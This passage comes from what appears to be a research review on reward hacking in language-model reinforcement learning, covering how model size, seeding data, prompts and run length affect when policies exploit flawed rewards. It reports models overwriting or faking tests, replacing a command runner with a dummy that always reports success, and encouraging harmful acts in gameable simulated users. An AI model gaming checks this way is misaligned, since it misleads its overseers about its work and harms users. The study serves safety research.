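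Both judges were 27B models, nearly seven times the size of the policy. Using a large judge doesn't prevent reward hacking if the judge reliably rewards the wrong thing. The bonus was also all or nothing, so a reward from a model judge can contain the kind of discrete loophole that the 2022 experiments lacked.

The odds ratio in the table helps explain the delays. It compares the odds that a successful answer contains the feature with the odds that an unsuccessful one does, using only the first 60 steps. When the ratio is near 1 or above, training on the real task tends to keep the feature or make it more common. When it is well below 1, better answers tend to lack the feature, and the policy takes longer to find the bonus. A developer could calculate this ratio in a short pilot, but only for a bias that someone already suspects.

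Ordinary benchmarks did not always reveal the damage. The policy trained on instructions with the self-praise bias scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained without a bias. But it scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by a language model, with 10.5 against 8.5. An automated auditor that read only the training logs detected all six cases of hacking. It compared early and late outputs, so it would have had little to compare in a pilot that ended before hacking began.

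After the policy found an exploit, the speed at which it adopted the exploit depended on how well it could produce it. When asked directly, the 4B model produced the other three features in at least 95% of attempts but the rigid format in only 66%. In training, the format's share among high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference. A larger model that could write the format reliably might adopt it much faster, but the main experiments used only the 4B policy.

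## Experiments with language models of different sizes on rewards with known loopholes

A larger language model may be able to cheat a test in more ways than a small one, but the small one may already be capable enough to cheat. To measure the effect of size, researchers can plant a loophole in a reward, train models of several sizes on that reward and count how often each one uses the loophole.

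Khalifa and colleagues tested models of different sizes on Countdown-Code, the number puzzle with an editable test file. They trained a smaller and a larger model from each of four groups of open-weight models on 4,000 puzzles, with eight rollouts per prompt, and only two of the eight models learned to hack.

The researchers then seeded the other six models by fine-tuning them on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle. They kept only the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. After the fine-tuning, they repeated the reinforcement learning.

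| Models | Smaller, trained directly | Larger, trained directly | Smaller, after seeding | Larger, after seeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3B and 8B) | No hacking | No hacking | Under 20% | Near zero |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct (3B and 7B) | About 60% | No hacking | Not compared | Over 96% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder (3B and 7B) | No hacking | Hacked | No sustained hacking | Not compared |
| Qwen3 (4B and 8B) | No hacking | No hacking | Under 20% | Over 96% |

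One smaller model and one larger model hacked under direct training, so size did not predict which models would hack. In both, hacking increased sharply around the time the true reward stopped improving. A pilot that ended while either model was still getting better at the puzzle could have missed the hacking.

After seeding, size seemed to matter much more. Of the three larger models, all but Llama-3.1-8B cheated almost every time, while none of the smaller ones kept cheating at a high rate. Training also changed fewer weights in the larger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. Still, a developer might conclude from these results that a model with three or four billion parameters is too weak to take up the exploit.

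### How much seeding a small model needs

That conclusion did not hold when Khalifa and colleagues made cheating more common in the fine-tuning data. They built sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% cheated, and trained three small models on each set. The hack rate of Llama-3.2-3B, which had stayed under 20% before, rose to about 80% with all three sets. The model was able to learn the exploit, so its size can't explain its low hack rate earlier.

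The other two small models responded less strongly. With 5% contamination, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B levelled off at about 40% and Qwen2.5-3B at about 19%. With 10% or 20% contamination, both ended between 45% and 52%.

We can't attribute the change in Llama-3.2-3B to the share of cheating solutions alone, because the two experiments used data sets of different sizes. The original set contained about 190 cheating solutions (1.2% of 15,599), while the 5% set contained 100, so the model hacked far more after training on fewer examples of cheating. The original set also had about 15,400 honest solutions, compared with 1,900 in the 5% set. The additional honest solutions may have made the model good enough at the puzzle that cheating earned it little extra reward. Among the 2,000-solution sets, all three models started hacking earlier when the share of cheating solutions was higher.

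Honest examples might also explain the odd result for Qwen2.5-3B. The Instruct version of this model hacked about 60% of the time without seeding. If this experiment used the same version, fine-tuning on the 5% set made it hack less, even though the set contained demonstrations of cheating.

The best evidence that the cheating solutions caused the hacking comes from an experiment that removed them. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the original set without its cheating solutions and repeated the same reinforcement learning, the hack rate stayed near zero. The true reward rose to about 0.78, higher than with any other remedy they tried.

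The examples also affected which exploit the model used. The seeded 7B model rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done, while the unseeded 3B Instruct model moved the target. A developer who had piloted on that 3B model might have protected the target and left the test file unprotected.

Seeding had a similar effect on a much smaller policy in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, which trained a 1.5B model to answer maths problems under a language-model judge. Such judges sometimes accept a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Before training, the policy wrote answers of this kind only 19 times in 174,760. At that rate, training with 256 answers per step would produce one about every 36 steps. The policy did not exploit the judge within 300 steps in three runs without seeding, but it did in all three matching runs with seeding.

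The researchers seeded 14 of these patterns at different rates. In the main set of runs, patterns that each made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples took hold in 0 of 112 opportunities, compared with 2 of 112 at 1.2% and 7 of 112 at 4%. This trend narrowly missed statistical significance. The seeding was also heavy, since the 14 patterns together replaced about a quarter of the examples.

Developers therefore also have to reproduce the fine-tuning data in a pilot. If the full run starts from a model fine-tuned on another model's solutions and the pilot doesn't, the pilot may lack the examples that make the exploit likely. Such examples can easily get into the data, as they did in Countdown-Code, where the fine-tuning filter kept every solution that passed the flawed test.

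### Exploits within reach of every size

Some exploits are simple enough that a small model finds them as readily as a large one. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017, into text and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to play them. In some puzzles, the observed reward that training optimizes differs from a hidden reward that measures the intended behaviour.

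In the Boat Race puzzle, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track but earns observed reward for stepping onto arrow tiles. Models of all four sizes learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The 7B and 14B models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero, while completing laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 50.

In another puzzle, Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a forbidden tile, and the observed reward includes the penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. Models of all four sizes learned to take the short path. In the two successful 7B runs, the observed reward was about 25 and the hidden reward about 10. At 14B, these rose to about 40 and 25, so the larger model played better, but the gap stayed at about 15. Çağatan and Zhao stopped the 14B runs on these two puzzles before they had converged, so the final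 figures might have been different.

Before reinforcement learning, all four models scored close to the minimum on both puzzles, with no comparable gap between the two rewards. Testing the models before this training would have given no warning of the exploits, but a reinforcement learning pilot on the 1.5B model would have revealed both. This resembles the earlier result that language models of two sizes overoptimized a learned reward model at the same KL divergence. A small pilot can reveal a flaw that even the smallest policy can easily find.

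These exploits were also much easier to find than the intended behaviour. A model that can read the grid quickly finds a nearby source of reward. No rollout in Boat Race completed a lap, so GRPO had nothing better to compare the exploit with. On Absent Supervisor, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it.

Size may have helped on Island Navigation, where the two rewards are the same and the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, because ending the episode quickly avoided a penalty for each further step. One 14B run reached nearly the maximum score by walking to the goal, though other runs at that size did not. The smaller models failed because they were bad at the real task, so a pilot using them would have made the reward look worse than it was for a more capable policy.

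It is debatable how much of this counts as cheating, because the prompts never stated the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told an untrained 235B model to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. The smaller models trained without that instruction, so their behaviour may partly reflect an unclear task.

### Opposite trends with size

In experiments that used conversations instead of puzzles, the effect of model size depended on the environment. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three environments (*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*). They used GRPO for 300 steps and repeated each run with three random seeds.

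A language model played the user and rewarded each reply according to how satisfied the user would be. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they would reward a reply the designers didn't want. One example is an aspiring fashion model who asks whether to start smoking to stay thin and hopes to hear yes. The other users gave feedback closer to the true reward. A policy could also please gameable users in harmless ways, such as by asking them a question, so it didn't have to exploit them to earn reward.

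Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the replies from 1 to 10 for harmful encouragement or, in the political environment, for siding with the user's ideology. The researchers subtracted the average score for ordinary users from the average for gameable ones, and used the largest difference during training as each model's level of exploitation. They then calculated the rank correlation between exploitation and model size. A correlation of 1 means the larger of any two models always exploited more, and −1 means it always exploited less.

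| Environment | Setting | Exploit | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | A therapy chatbot talks to users with an existing problem | Encouraging the problem behaviour | −0.84 |
| Action Advice | A general chatbot advises users who are considering something harmful for the first time | Encouraging them to do it | +0.81 |
| Political Question-Answer | A chatbot discusses politics | Echoing the user's views | +0.72 |

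A pilot on one of the smaller models would have exaggerated the problem in Therapy Talk and given false reassurance in the other two environments.

Therapy Talk and Action Advice are similar tasks, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step to find out why their trends differed. In the original Action Advice, the policy had to recognize gameable users from signs in their writing that they wanted approval, whereas the Therapy Talk prompt listed character traits such as being insecure and easily persuaded.

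The researchers first told the policy that it was a therapist. This alone removed the positive correlation between size and exploitation. Next, they added the character traits to the prompt, which moved the correlation slightly towards the one in Therapy Talk, but the effect varied too much to be reliable. Last, they gave both groups of users messages in the same style, so that the policy could no longer identify gameable users by their tone. The correlation came close to the negative one in Therapy Talk only after this last change.

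Their explanation is that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution, such as a therapist's role or a stated vulnerability, but are also better at noticing a subtle wish for approval and exploiting it. Each change built on the one before, so the experiment can't show the effect of equal writing styles without the therapist role.

Among the five Qwen1.5 models in Therapy Talk, the largest ones exploited gameable users much less than the smallest ones. The 4B model showed no increase in exploitation for the first half of training, but then its exploitation rose sharply and overtook that of both smaller models. A 150-step pilot on this model would have missed the rise. The training reward would not have revealed it either, since the 4B, 7B and 14B models all ended with similar rewards.

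The researchers suggest that safety training held the 4B model back at first, and that once this protection failed, the model was capable enough to exploit users more effectively than the smaller ones. They didn't test this directly. If they are right, a medium-sized model may be a worse choice for a short pilot than either a smaller or a larger one, because it can be slow to start exploiting users but effective once it starts.

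Real users might not produce the same trends. Three human raters broadly agreed with GPT-4.1-mini's harm scores, but the model that simulated user satisfaction agreed poorly with a second language model. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show which trend would continue in frontier models.

### Knowing an exploit and using it

A model may fail to exploit a loophole because it can't find it or because it rarely tries. EleutherAI encountered this difference when it tried to make Qwen 3 models hack its djinn coding problems. The researchers varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and in some runs gave the models feedback and a second attempt. Even so, the gap between the rewards from the flawed and secure verifiers grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself.

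EleutherAI then used supervised fine-tuning to train models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 other types. Qwen 3 4B was too weak to study further because it failed to find many of the exploits and its honest programs often failed on unusual inputs. Qwen 3 32B could find exploits about as well as GPT-OSS 20B when asked, but rarely used them unprompted. Fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, but it sometimes added ability too, since a few exploits appeared only after fine-tuning.

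EleutherAI suspects that the Qwen models progressed slowly in reinforcement learning for the same reason that they rarely used exploits unprompted. If so, a larger Qwen model might not have helped in the pilot, because the models were limited by how readily they used exploits rather than by how many they could find.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute used open models to try to reproduce an Anthropic study of reward hacking. This work also distinguished knowing about a loophole from using it. The researchers trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion to solve difficult programming problems in an environment with three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, exit with a success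 code before the tests ran, or add a configuration file that changed how the tests behaved.

In one set of runs, the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack in most of the settings the researchers tried. In another set, the researchers removed the descriptions and trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the exploits, such as invented news articles and blog posts. Both Olmo models learned to hack with each of two random seeds, while neither GPT-OSS model did.

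The documents taught the models about the exploits. Seeded models mentioned one of the three exploits in 25% to 30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with at most 7% for the original models. But before reinforcement learning, the seeded models hardly ever used an exploit unless the prompt encouraged it. When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the descriptions in the prompt, all four models hacked.

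In these runs, whether a model hacked could be predicted from its family but not from its size. A pilot on the 7B Olmo model would have predicted the 32B result, but a pilot on the 120B GPT-OSS model would have led to the wrong prediction for the 7B Olmo model. However, the Olmo runs started from models that hadn't yet gone through instruction or safety training, while the GPT-OSS runs started from the finished models that OpenAI released. Some of the difference between families may come from the stage at which seeding began.

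GPT-OSS is also not generally resistant to hacking. After EleutherAI fine-tuned the 20B version on examples, it readily used new exploits, perhaps because examples teach a model to carry out an exploit, while documents only describe it. The 120B version has learned to hack without any seeding. Researchers trained it and the much larger Kimi K2.5 on a varied collection of exploitable coding environments without telling either model about the exploits, and both found some fairly easily.

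In that experiment, GPT-OSS 120b often wrote that it could cheat and then looked for a way. In one environment designed to resist simple tricks, it replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. Kimi K2.5 most often copied the expected outputs into its code. It hacked less at the start and never found an exploit in one of the software-repair environments. The researchers had more trouble finding good training settings for Kimi K2.5, so its lower rate may not be due to the model itself.

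So the same 120B model did not hack in one set of coding environments but hacked reliably in another, where it had less prior information about the exploits. The second experiment had many more kinds of exploit, and its environments were ordered to encourage exploration. A pilot that finds no hacking in one coding environment is therefore weak evidence about another, even if the pilot uses the same model as the full run.

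### What predicts exploitation besides size

Safety training may explain much of the apparent effect of size in Therapy Talk. Eshuijs and colleagues also trained two base models in this environment, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, which had no chat training. Both exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. Two base models are a small sample, and chat training changes more than how a model handles harmful requests. Still, the result is a reason not to pilot on a base model when the full run will use a chat model, or the reverse.

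How well safety training will hold up is hard to predict. The 4B, 7B and 14B Qwen1.5 chat models all began Therapy Talk treating the two groups of users alike, but their final results differed widely. Most of the seven safety benchmarks that the researchers compared with the results also predicted them poorly. The best predictor was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. Models that did better on it exploited users less in Action Advice (a correlation of −0.87), but in Therapy Talk the correlation was weak and had the opposite sign.

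Earlier reinforcement learning can also affect exploit rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 identical tasks, and R1-Zero had the much higher exploit rate mentioned earlier. The two models are the same size, so size can't explain the difference. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against drawing a general conclusion about scale from hack rates across models, because prompts, tools and training differ as well.

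Countdown-Code offers more direct evidence that hacking learned from one reward can carry over to another task. Khalifa and colleagues gave their trained models ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models had learned to tamper with the problem or its test on the number puzzle, but on HumanEval they cheated by writing the answers to the visible tests directly into their programs.

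*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) avoided this kind of carry-over by using two small models from before reinforcement learning on checkable answers became standard, so any hacking would come from the experiment's own training. This makes sense for studying how hacking begins, but a developer who ran a pilot on such a model would leave out earlier reinforcement learning that the model in the full run may have had.

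The wording of the prompt also affects how soon hacking appears and whether a later check finds it. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six different endings to a prompt that described the exploits. The model learned to hack with all six, and soonest when the prompt ended with a request to hack. Khalifa and colleagues told two of their seeded models during training that they could override the test, and both did so nearly every time. When the researchers removed that sentence from the prompt, the same models almost stopped hacking. A developer who checks a pilot model with a different prompt from the one used in training could therefore see almost no hacking in a model that has fully learned the exploit.

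## Experiments and records on run length: exploits that appear late in training

A pilot with the same model, reward and prompts as the full run can still miss an exploit if it stops too soon. The best-known case, which predates today's language models, is *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which simulated agents at OpenAI played hide-and-seek for hundreds of millions of rounds. The agents kept finding new strategies long after the researchers thought there were none left to find.

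One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with walls, boxes and ramps. At each time step, the hiders earned 1 if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers earned the opposite. Agents could drag boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they earned no reward for touching anything. A round, or episode, lasted 240 steps, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 96.

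| New strategy | Total episodes when it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| Hiders build forts out of boxes and walls | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get into the forts | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena | 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" on boxes | 380 million |
| Hiders lock the boxes as well | 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* and the others from the paper.

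A run that ended at 20 million episodes would have shown agents chasing each other and making little use of the boxes and ramps. A run that ended at 90 million would have shown the hiders safe in their forts, and one that ended at 130 million would have shown the ramps locked away and the contest apparently settled. At that stage, Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies. The next one appeared after another 270 million episodes, more than twice as many as the agents had needed to reach that stage.

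Then the seekers found a flaw in the simulator, which let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground. They dragged a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp and stepped onto the box. By gripping the box, a seeker could ride it to the hiders' fort and look over the wall. In one measurement, the agents took 34 hours and 132 million episodes to reach the ramp-locking stage. At that pace, box surfing would take about four days to appear, so a three-day run would have missed it.

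Baker and colleagues also saw hiders leave the arena behind a shield of boxes and saw agents exploit inaccuracies in the simulated physics, but they don't report when these behaviours began.

The reward curve would have been a poor guide to these behaviors. Each team's reward depended on how well the other team played, and a new skill didn't always change that reward. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all. Box surfing did show up in a measure of how far the boxes moved, but only as a slight increase.

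A pilot with smaller batches might not have reached even the ramp-locking stage. The default batch contained 64,000 short stretches of play. Halving it made little difference to the number of episodes the agents needed, but OpenAI reports that with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 they never reached that stage in the episodes allowed.

We should be careful about applying this to language models. In hide-and-seek, the task keeps changing because each team has to respond to the other. Seekers had little reason to surf until the hiders locked the ramps. A single policy trained on a fixed reward has no opponent to create that pressure. Box surfing also exploited the environment rather than the reward, since the surfing seekers did find the hiders.

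### Planted keywords in a small language model

In May 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that hosts reinforcement learning runs, measured how long a language model takes to adopt an exploit when the reward stays fixed. It rewarded Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for writing stories about an ancient forest, and secretly added a reward for using a particular word. The total reward was

(1 − w) × (visible score) + w × (hidden score)

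where the visible score measures the stated task, the hidden score is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't, and w sets how much the word counts. The prompt never mentioned the word. Each word had its own run of 100 steps with 128 rollouts per step.

| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
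| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Only the three most common words passed half by step 20. If the developer had set half as the threshold for onset, a 20-step pilot would have missed the same flaw in the other three rewards. Even the full 100 steps would have missed it in the reward for "Tuesday". The model could already write that word but rarely did so at first.

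Forecasts for the rare words based on the common ones would also have been poor. Above about 1%, each doubling of the starting rate saved three to five steps. If that trend had continued down to 0.16%, "Tuesday" would have passed 50% between steps 28 and 35.

The lowest starting rates in the table are imprecise. Prime Intellect doesn't give the sample size, but all six percentages fit counts out of 640 stories (for example, 1/640 is 0.16% and 535/640 is 83.59%). If the sample size was 640, the rate for "Tuesday" comes from a single story. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.004% to 0.87%, which includes the measured rates for "copper" and "ocean". "Tuesday" may have been slow because its true rate was much lower than 0.16%, or because it is hard to fit into a story about an ancient forest.

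Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe and that rare ones only take longer. A test of six words can't establish this, especially since the model had written all six before training. The company itself lists a nonzero initial chance of producing the exploit as a condition for hacking. Its result does show that a low starting rate doesn't protect against an exploit if the run is long enough.

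A developer who didn't know the rewarded word might still have noticed the "Tuesday" exploit by watching for shifts in vocabulary. The model moved from fairy tales towards adventure stories, where a weekday fits more easily, and the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points. The same check would have missed the "copper" exploit. That word fits easily into a forest story, as in "copper-colored leaves", and learning to use it changed almost nothing else.

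### Why a stalled task favours the exploit

Prime Intellect then changed the visible task but kept "silver" as the word that earned the hidden reward. The model now had to write short texts that met a list of requirements, such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences.

| How the visible task was scored | Visible score during training | Steps until half the answers contained "silver" |
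|---|---|---|
| All requirements must be met at once | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Meeting any one requirement is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The model adopted the exploit fastest when the visible task was either impossible or already solved. Prime Intellect explains this as a competition between gradients, the directions in which each part of the reward pushes the model's weights. When every answer gets the same visible score, whether 0 or 1, the visible task produces no gradient, so the model can learn only the hidden word.

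The GRPO formula shows how strong this effect is. If one answer in a group of 16 contains "silver" and all 16 have the same visible score, that answer has an advantage of nearly 4, however small w is. If the visible scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.15 and w is 0.1, the word adds only about 0.7 to the answer's advantage, and a better answer without the word can easily get a higher advantage.

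This account implies that trying to block a known exploit can backfire. When Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v", which "silver" breaks, the model hacked more readily. So many ordinary words contain a "v" that the visible score could no longer rise far, and once it levelled off, the hidden reward became the main influence on training.

The table is only moderate evidence for the theory. Deng and colleagues' repeated runs show that onset can vary a lot by chance, so the gap between 47 and 51 steps means little. The two tasks that the model could gradually improve on also don't fit perfectly. With all the requirements, the visible score rose further than with seven, yet the model adopted "silver" 19 steps sooner. Perhaps the score was by then so close to its maximum that improving it no longer competed with adopting "silver".

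Other experiments do support the theory. In Countdown-Code, hacking increased sharply around the time the models stopped improving at the puzzle, and policies trained against language-model judges exploited the judges only on hard prompts.

The change was also quick once it began. The share of answers containing "silver" stayed near zero at first, then rose to about half over roughly 20 steps. Prime Intellect reports that the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the share reaching half. This is largely arithmetic, because the variance of any yes-or-no feature is greatest when half the answers have it. Watching for the peak would therefore give a developer no earlier warning than counting the word.

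Prime Intellect varied only the system prompt in its tests of a larger model. With no system prompt, the 1B version of Llama passed the hacking threshold at step 64 and the 3B version at step 66. When the prompt allowed the model to optimize for any scoring pattern, the 1B model passed the threshold at step 51, while the 3B model did not pass it within 100 steps. A run just long enough to expose an exploit in a small model may therefore be too short for a larger one.

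### When doubling the run changed little

More training steps don't always lead to more hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems. The environment checked each program by calling run_tests(), a function the model could overwrite. Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5. The researchers used GRPO with 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, and ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

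On Wong and colleagues' easy dataset, where the model solved 49% of the problems before training, six of the ten runs had turned to hacking by step 400. A run counted as hacking if exploits outnumbered correct answers. To find out whether the other four were just slower, they continued all ten to step 800. In every run, the hack rate on test problems and the share of problems solved barely changed. They conclude that the easier problems changed what the model learned rather than just delaying the exploit.

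This is direct evidence against the idea that every flawed reward gets hacked if training goes on long enough. But only the four clean runs could have shown a late start. Even if none of four runs starts hacking, the true chance of a late start could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. The researchers didn't have the budget to extend their other runs, and 800 steps is a short run by the standards of large laboratories.

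The result is compatible with Prime Intellect's. The "Tuesday" run ended while the word was still spreading, so more steps would almost certainly have mattered. In the clean LeetCode runs, the model had apparently settled. With a starting pass rate of 49%, many groups would have contained both passes and failures, which gives honest solutions a strong gradient from the first step. Once a policy has settled, it tends to produce similar answers, which give training little to select from. Another 400 steps may then add much less search than the first 400.

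A developer might therefore check whether a policy's behaviour has stopped changing before deciding that a pilot was long enough. This test can fail. In hide-and-seek, the agents' strategies stayed the same for 270 million episodes before the seekers started surfing, and the seekers' opponents were still learning all that time. The closest equivalent in language-model training would be a full run that introduces new tasks or tools after the policy has settled.

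### How long the largest runs have become

Late exploits matter more when full runs are much longer than pilots, and that gap has widened with recent models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, one of the first openly documented reasoning models, with 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. According to Khatri and colleagues, this was 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. For the related model R1, the research organization Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 6 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 20% of pretraining compute. These figures cover different models and come from different methods, but in both cases reinforcement learning used much less compute than pretraining.

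Khatri and colleagues also report that OpenAI increased this compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI chose to expand the training that follows pretraining for GPT-5, released in 2025, because it brought better returns. OpenAI probably used less total training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, since it couldn't yet scale up this later stage fast enough to match that total.

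By early 2026, training after pretraining could use more compute than pretraining itself. This was true of the coding model described in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), which the company made by scaling reinforcement learning 20 times further on the same pretrained model as its predecessor. If we treat the predecessor as a pilot for Composer 1.5, the pilot had only a twentieth of the reinforcement learning. Writing later about Composer 2.5, Cursor said that problems it had diagnosed with monitoring tools showed that large-scale reinforcement learning requires increasing care.

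These figures measure compute, and the number of training steps may have grown less, because a developer can also use compute for longer attempts, larger batches or a bigger model. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that there is little public data on this kind of scaling.

Published research gives step counts more often. ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, trained a 1.5B model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues then trained an 8B model for 7,400 steps with a recipe they called ScaleRL. They also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, for 7,100 steps. Scout activates only part of its network for each word. Their 8B run had 74 times as many steps as Prime Intellect's runs, which cost as little as 64 cents each.

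### What the early part of a long run can forecast

The ScaleRL experiments are the best evidence that part of a run can predict the rest, at least for the pass rate. Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, R₀ the starting pass rate and A the ceiling the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. They left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours or so, which made the fits more stable. For the 8B model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely matched the next 50,000. For Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the pass rate up to 45,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

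This success concerns gradual gains on problems like those in training. The validation set's 1,000 problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and even without reward hacking, a policy's progress on other problems could differ from the curve. In runs with small batches, performance on outside benchmarks stalled early while the validation pass rate kept improving, so a developer who followed only the validation curve would have missed the stall.

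*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the ceiling in the ScaleRL formula becomes visible only late in training, after more compute than most developers can afford. Several groups have therefore used a simpler curve, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the pass rate. Both curves explained over 99% of the variation in existing measurements on average. Their forecasts were very reliable for maths up to twice the compute, but varied more for coding and planning. So a near-perfect fit doesn't guarantee a good forecast, and developers sometimes increase training by much more than a factor of two. Composer 1.5 had 20 times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor.

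A policy may also have more to find after its curve levels off. *BroRL* (2025) continued training a ProRL model whose progress had stalled at about 3,000 steps. With the original 16 rollouts per prompt, its average maths score rose from 61.69 to 62.08, then slipped to 62.02. With 512 rollouts per prompt, it reached 62.85 after only 134 more steps. The gain is small, but training for more steps with 16 rollouts didn't produce it. If a wider search can find better honest solutions after a plateau, it could also find exploits.

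### From more steps to new exploits

The simplest reason long runs find more exploits is that they contain more attempts. A 7,400-step run with Khatri and colleagues' usual batch of 768 rollouts produces about 5.7 million rollouts, compared with 12,800 in one of Prime Intellect's runs.

Training can also make an exploit more likely on each attempt. An exploit may require several actions in a row, and training on the real task can make some of them common. Suppose an exploit requires three actions and the policy initially produces each with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The whole sequence then occurs once in a million attempts. If training raises two of the probabilities to 50%, it occurs once in 400. Something like this probably happened in hide-and-seek, where seekers learned to climb ramps to enter forts and later needed the same skill to get onto a box.

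Language models can also gain new abilities during a long training run. Khatri and colleagues say ProRL uncovered solution strategies beyond what its base model could do. In its February 2026 article, Epoch AI similarly argues that more reinforcement learning can let a model do tasks it couldn't do before, however much compute it spent on each answer. Both arguments could apply to exploits as well as honest strategies. A policy can also lose a restraint during training, which may be why a 4B chat model in the experiments on gameable users began to exploit them only in the second half of its run.

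Gains from legitimate solutions also shrink as training continues. In the ScaleRL formula with B equal to 2, a model has made 80% of its total gain by twice C_mid and 94% by four times C_mid. Doubling the run between those points adds 14% of the total, while the reward for an exploit does not shrink. For the 8B model, the fitted ceiling was a pass rate of 0.61, so about 39% of attempts would fail even after very long training. If the reward had a loophole, a policy would gain the most by using it on those attempts.

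One part of the ScaleRL recipe could strengthen this effect. Once the policy solves a problem at least 90% of the time, the trainer permanently removes that problem from later passes through the data. This filter improved the final pass rate, but it also makes the mix of problems harder as training goes on. According to Prime Intellect, problems that the policy almost never solves are among those where an exploit faces the least competition from legitimate solutions. A short pilot would end before the trainer had removed many of the easy problems. Khatri and colleagues were studying pass rates and didn't test whether the filter affects hacking.

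Longer episodes give a policy more chances to find an exploit. If a policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to tamper with its environment at each action, it will do so in 0.2% of episodes with 20 actions and in nearly 5% of episodes with 500. Developers often save money by keeping episodes short in early experiments. Khatri and colleagues limited their models to about 12,000 tokens (pieces of text) of thinking in most runs to speed up their experiments, and to about 32,000 in some later runs. The longer limit slowed progress at first but eventually led to a higher pass rate, so a short pilot would have favoured the shorter limit.

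A policy that works for hundreds of actions usually also has tools, such as a command line or a file editor, and each tool adds flaws the policy could exploit. The evidence for this route to reward hacking is mostly indirect. MONA links longer optimization horizons to harder exploits, but it varied how far ahead the reward counted, not how long an attempt lasted, so it doesn't settle the matter. The ScaleRL models only wrote answers to maths and coding problems, so their smooth curves are weak evidence about a policy that can spend hours inside the system that scores it.

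## Observations of frontier models in training, testing and use

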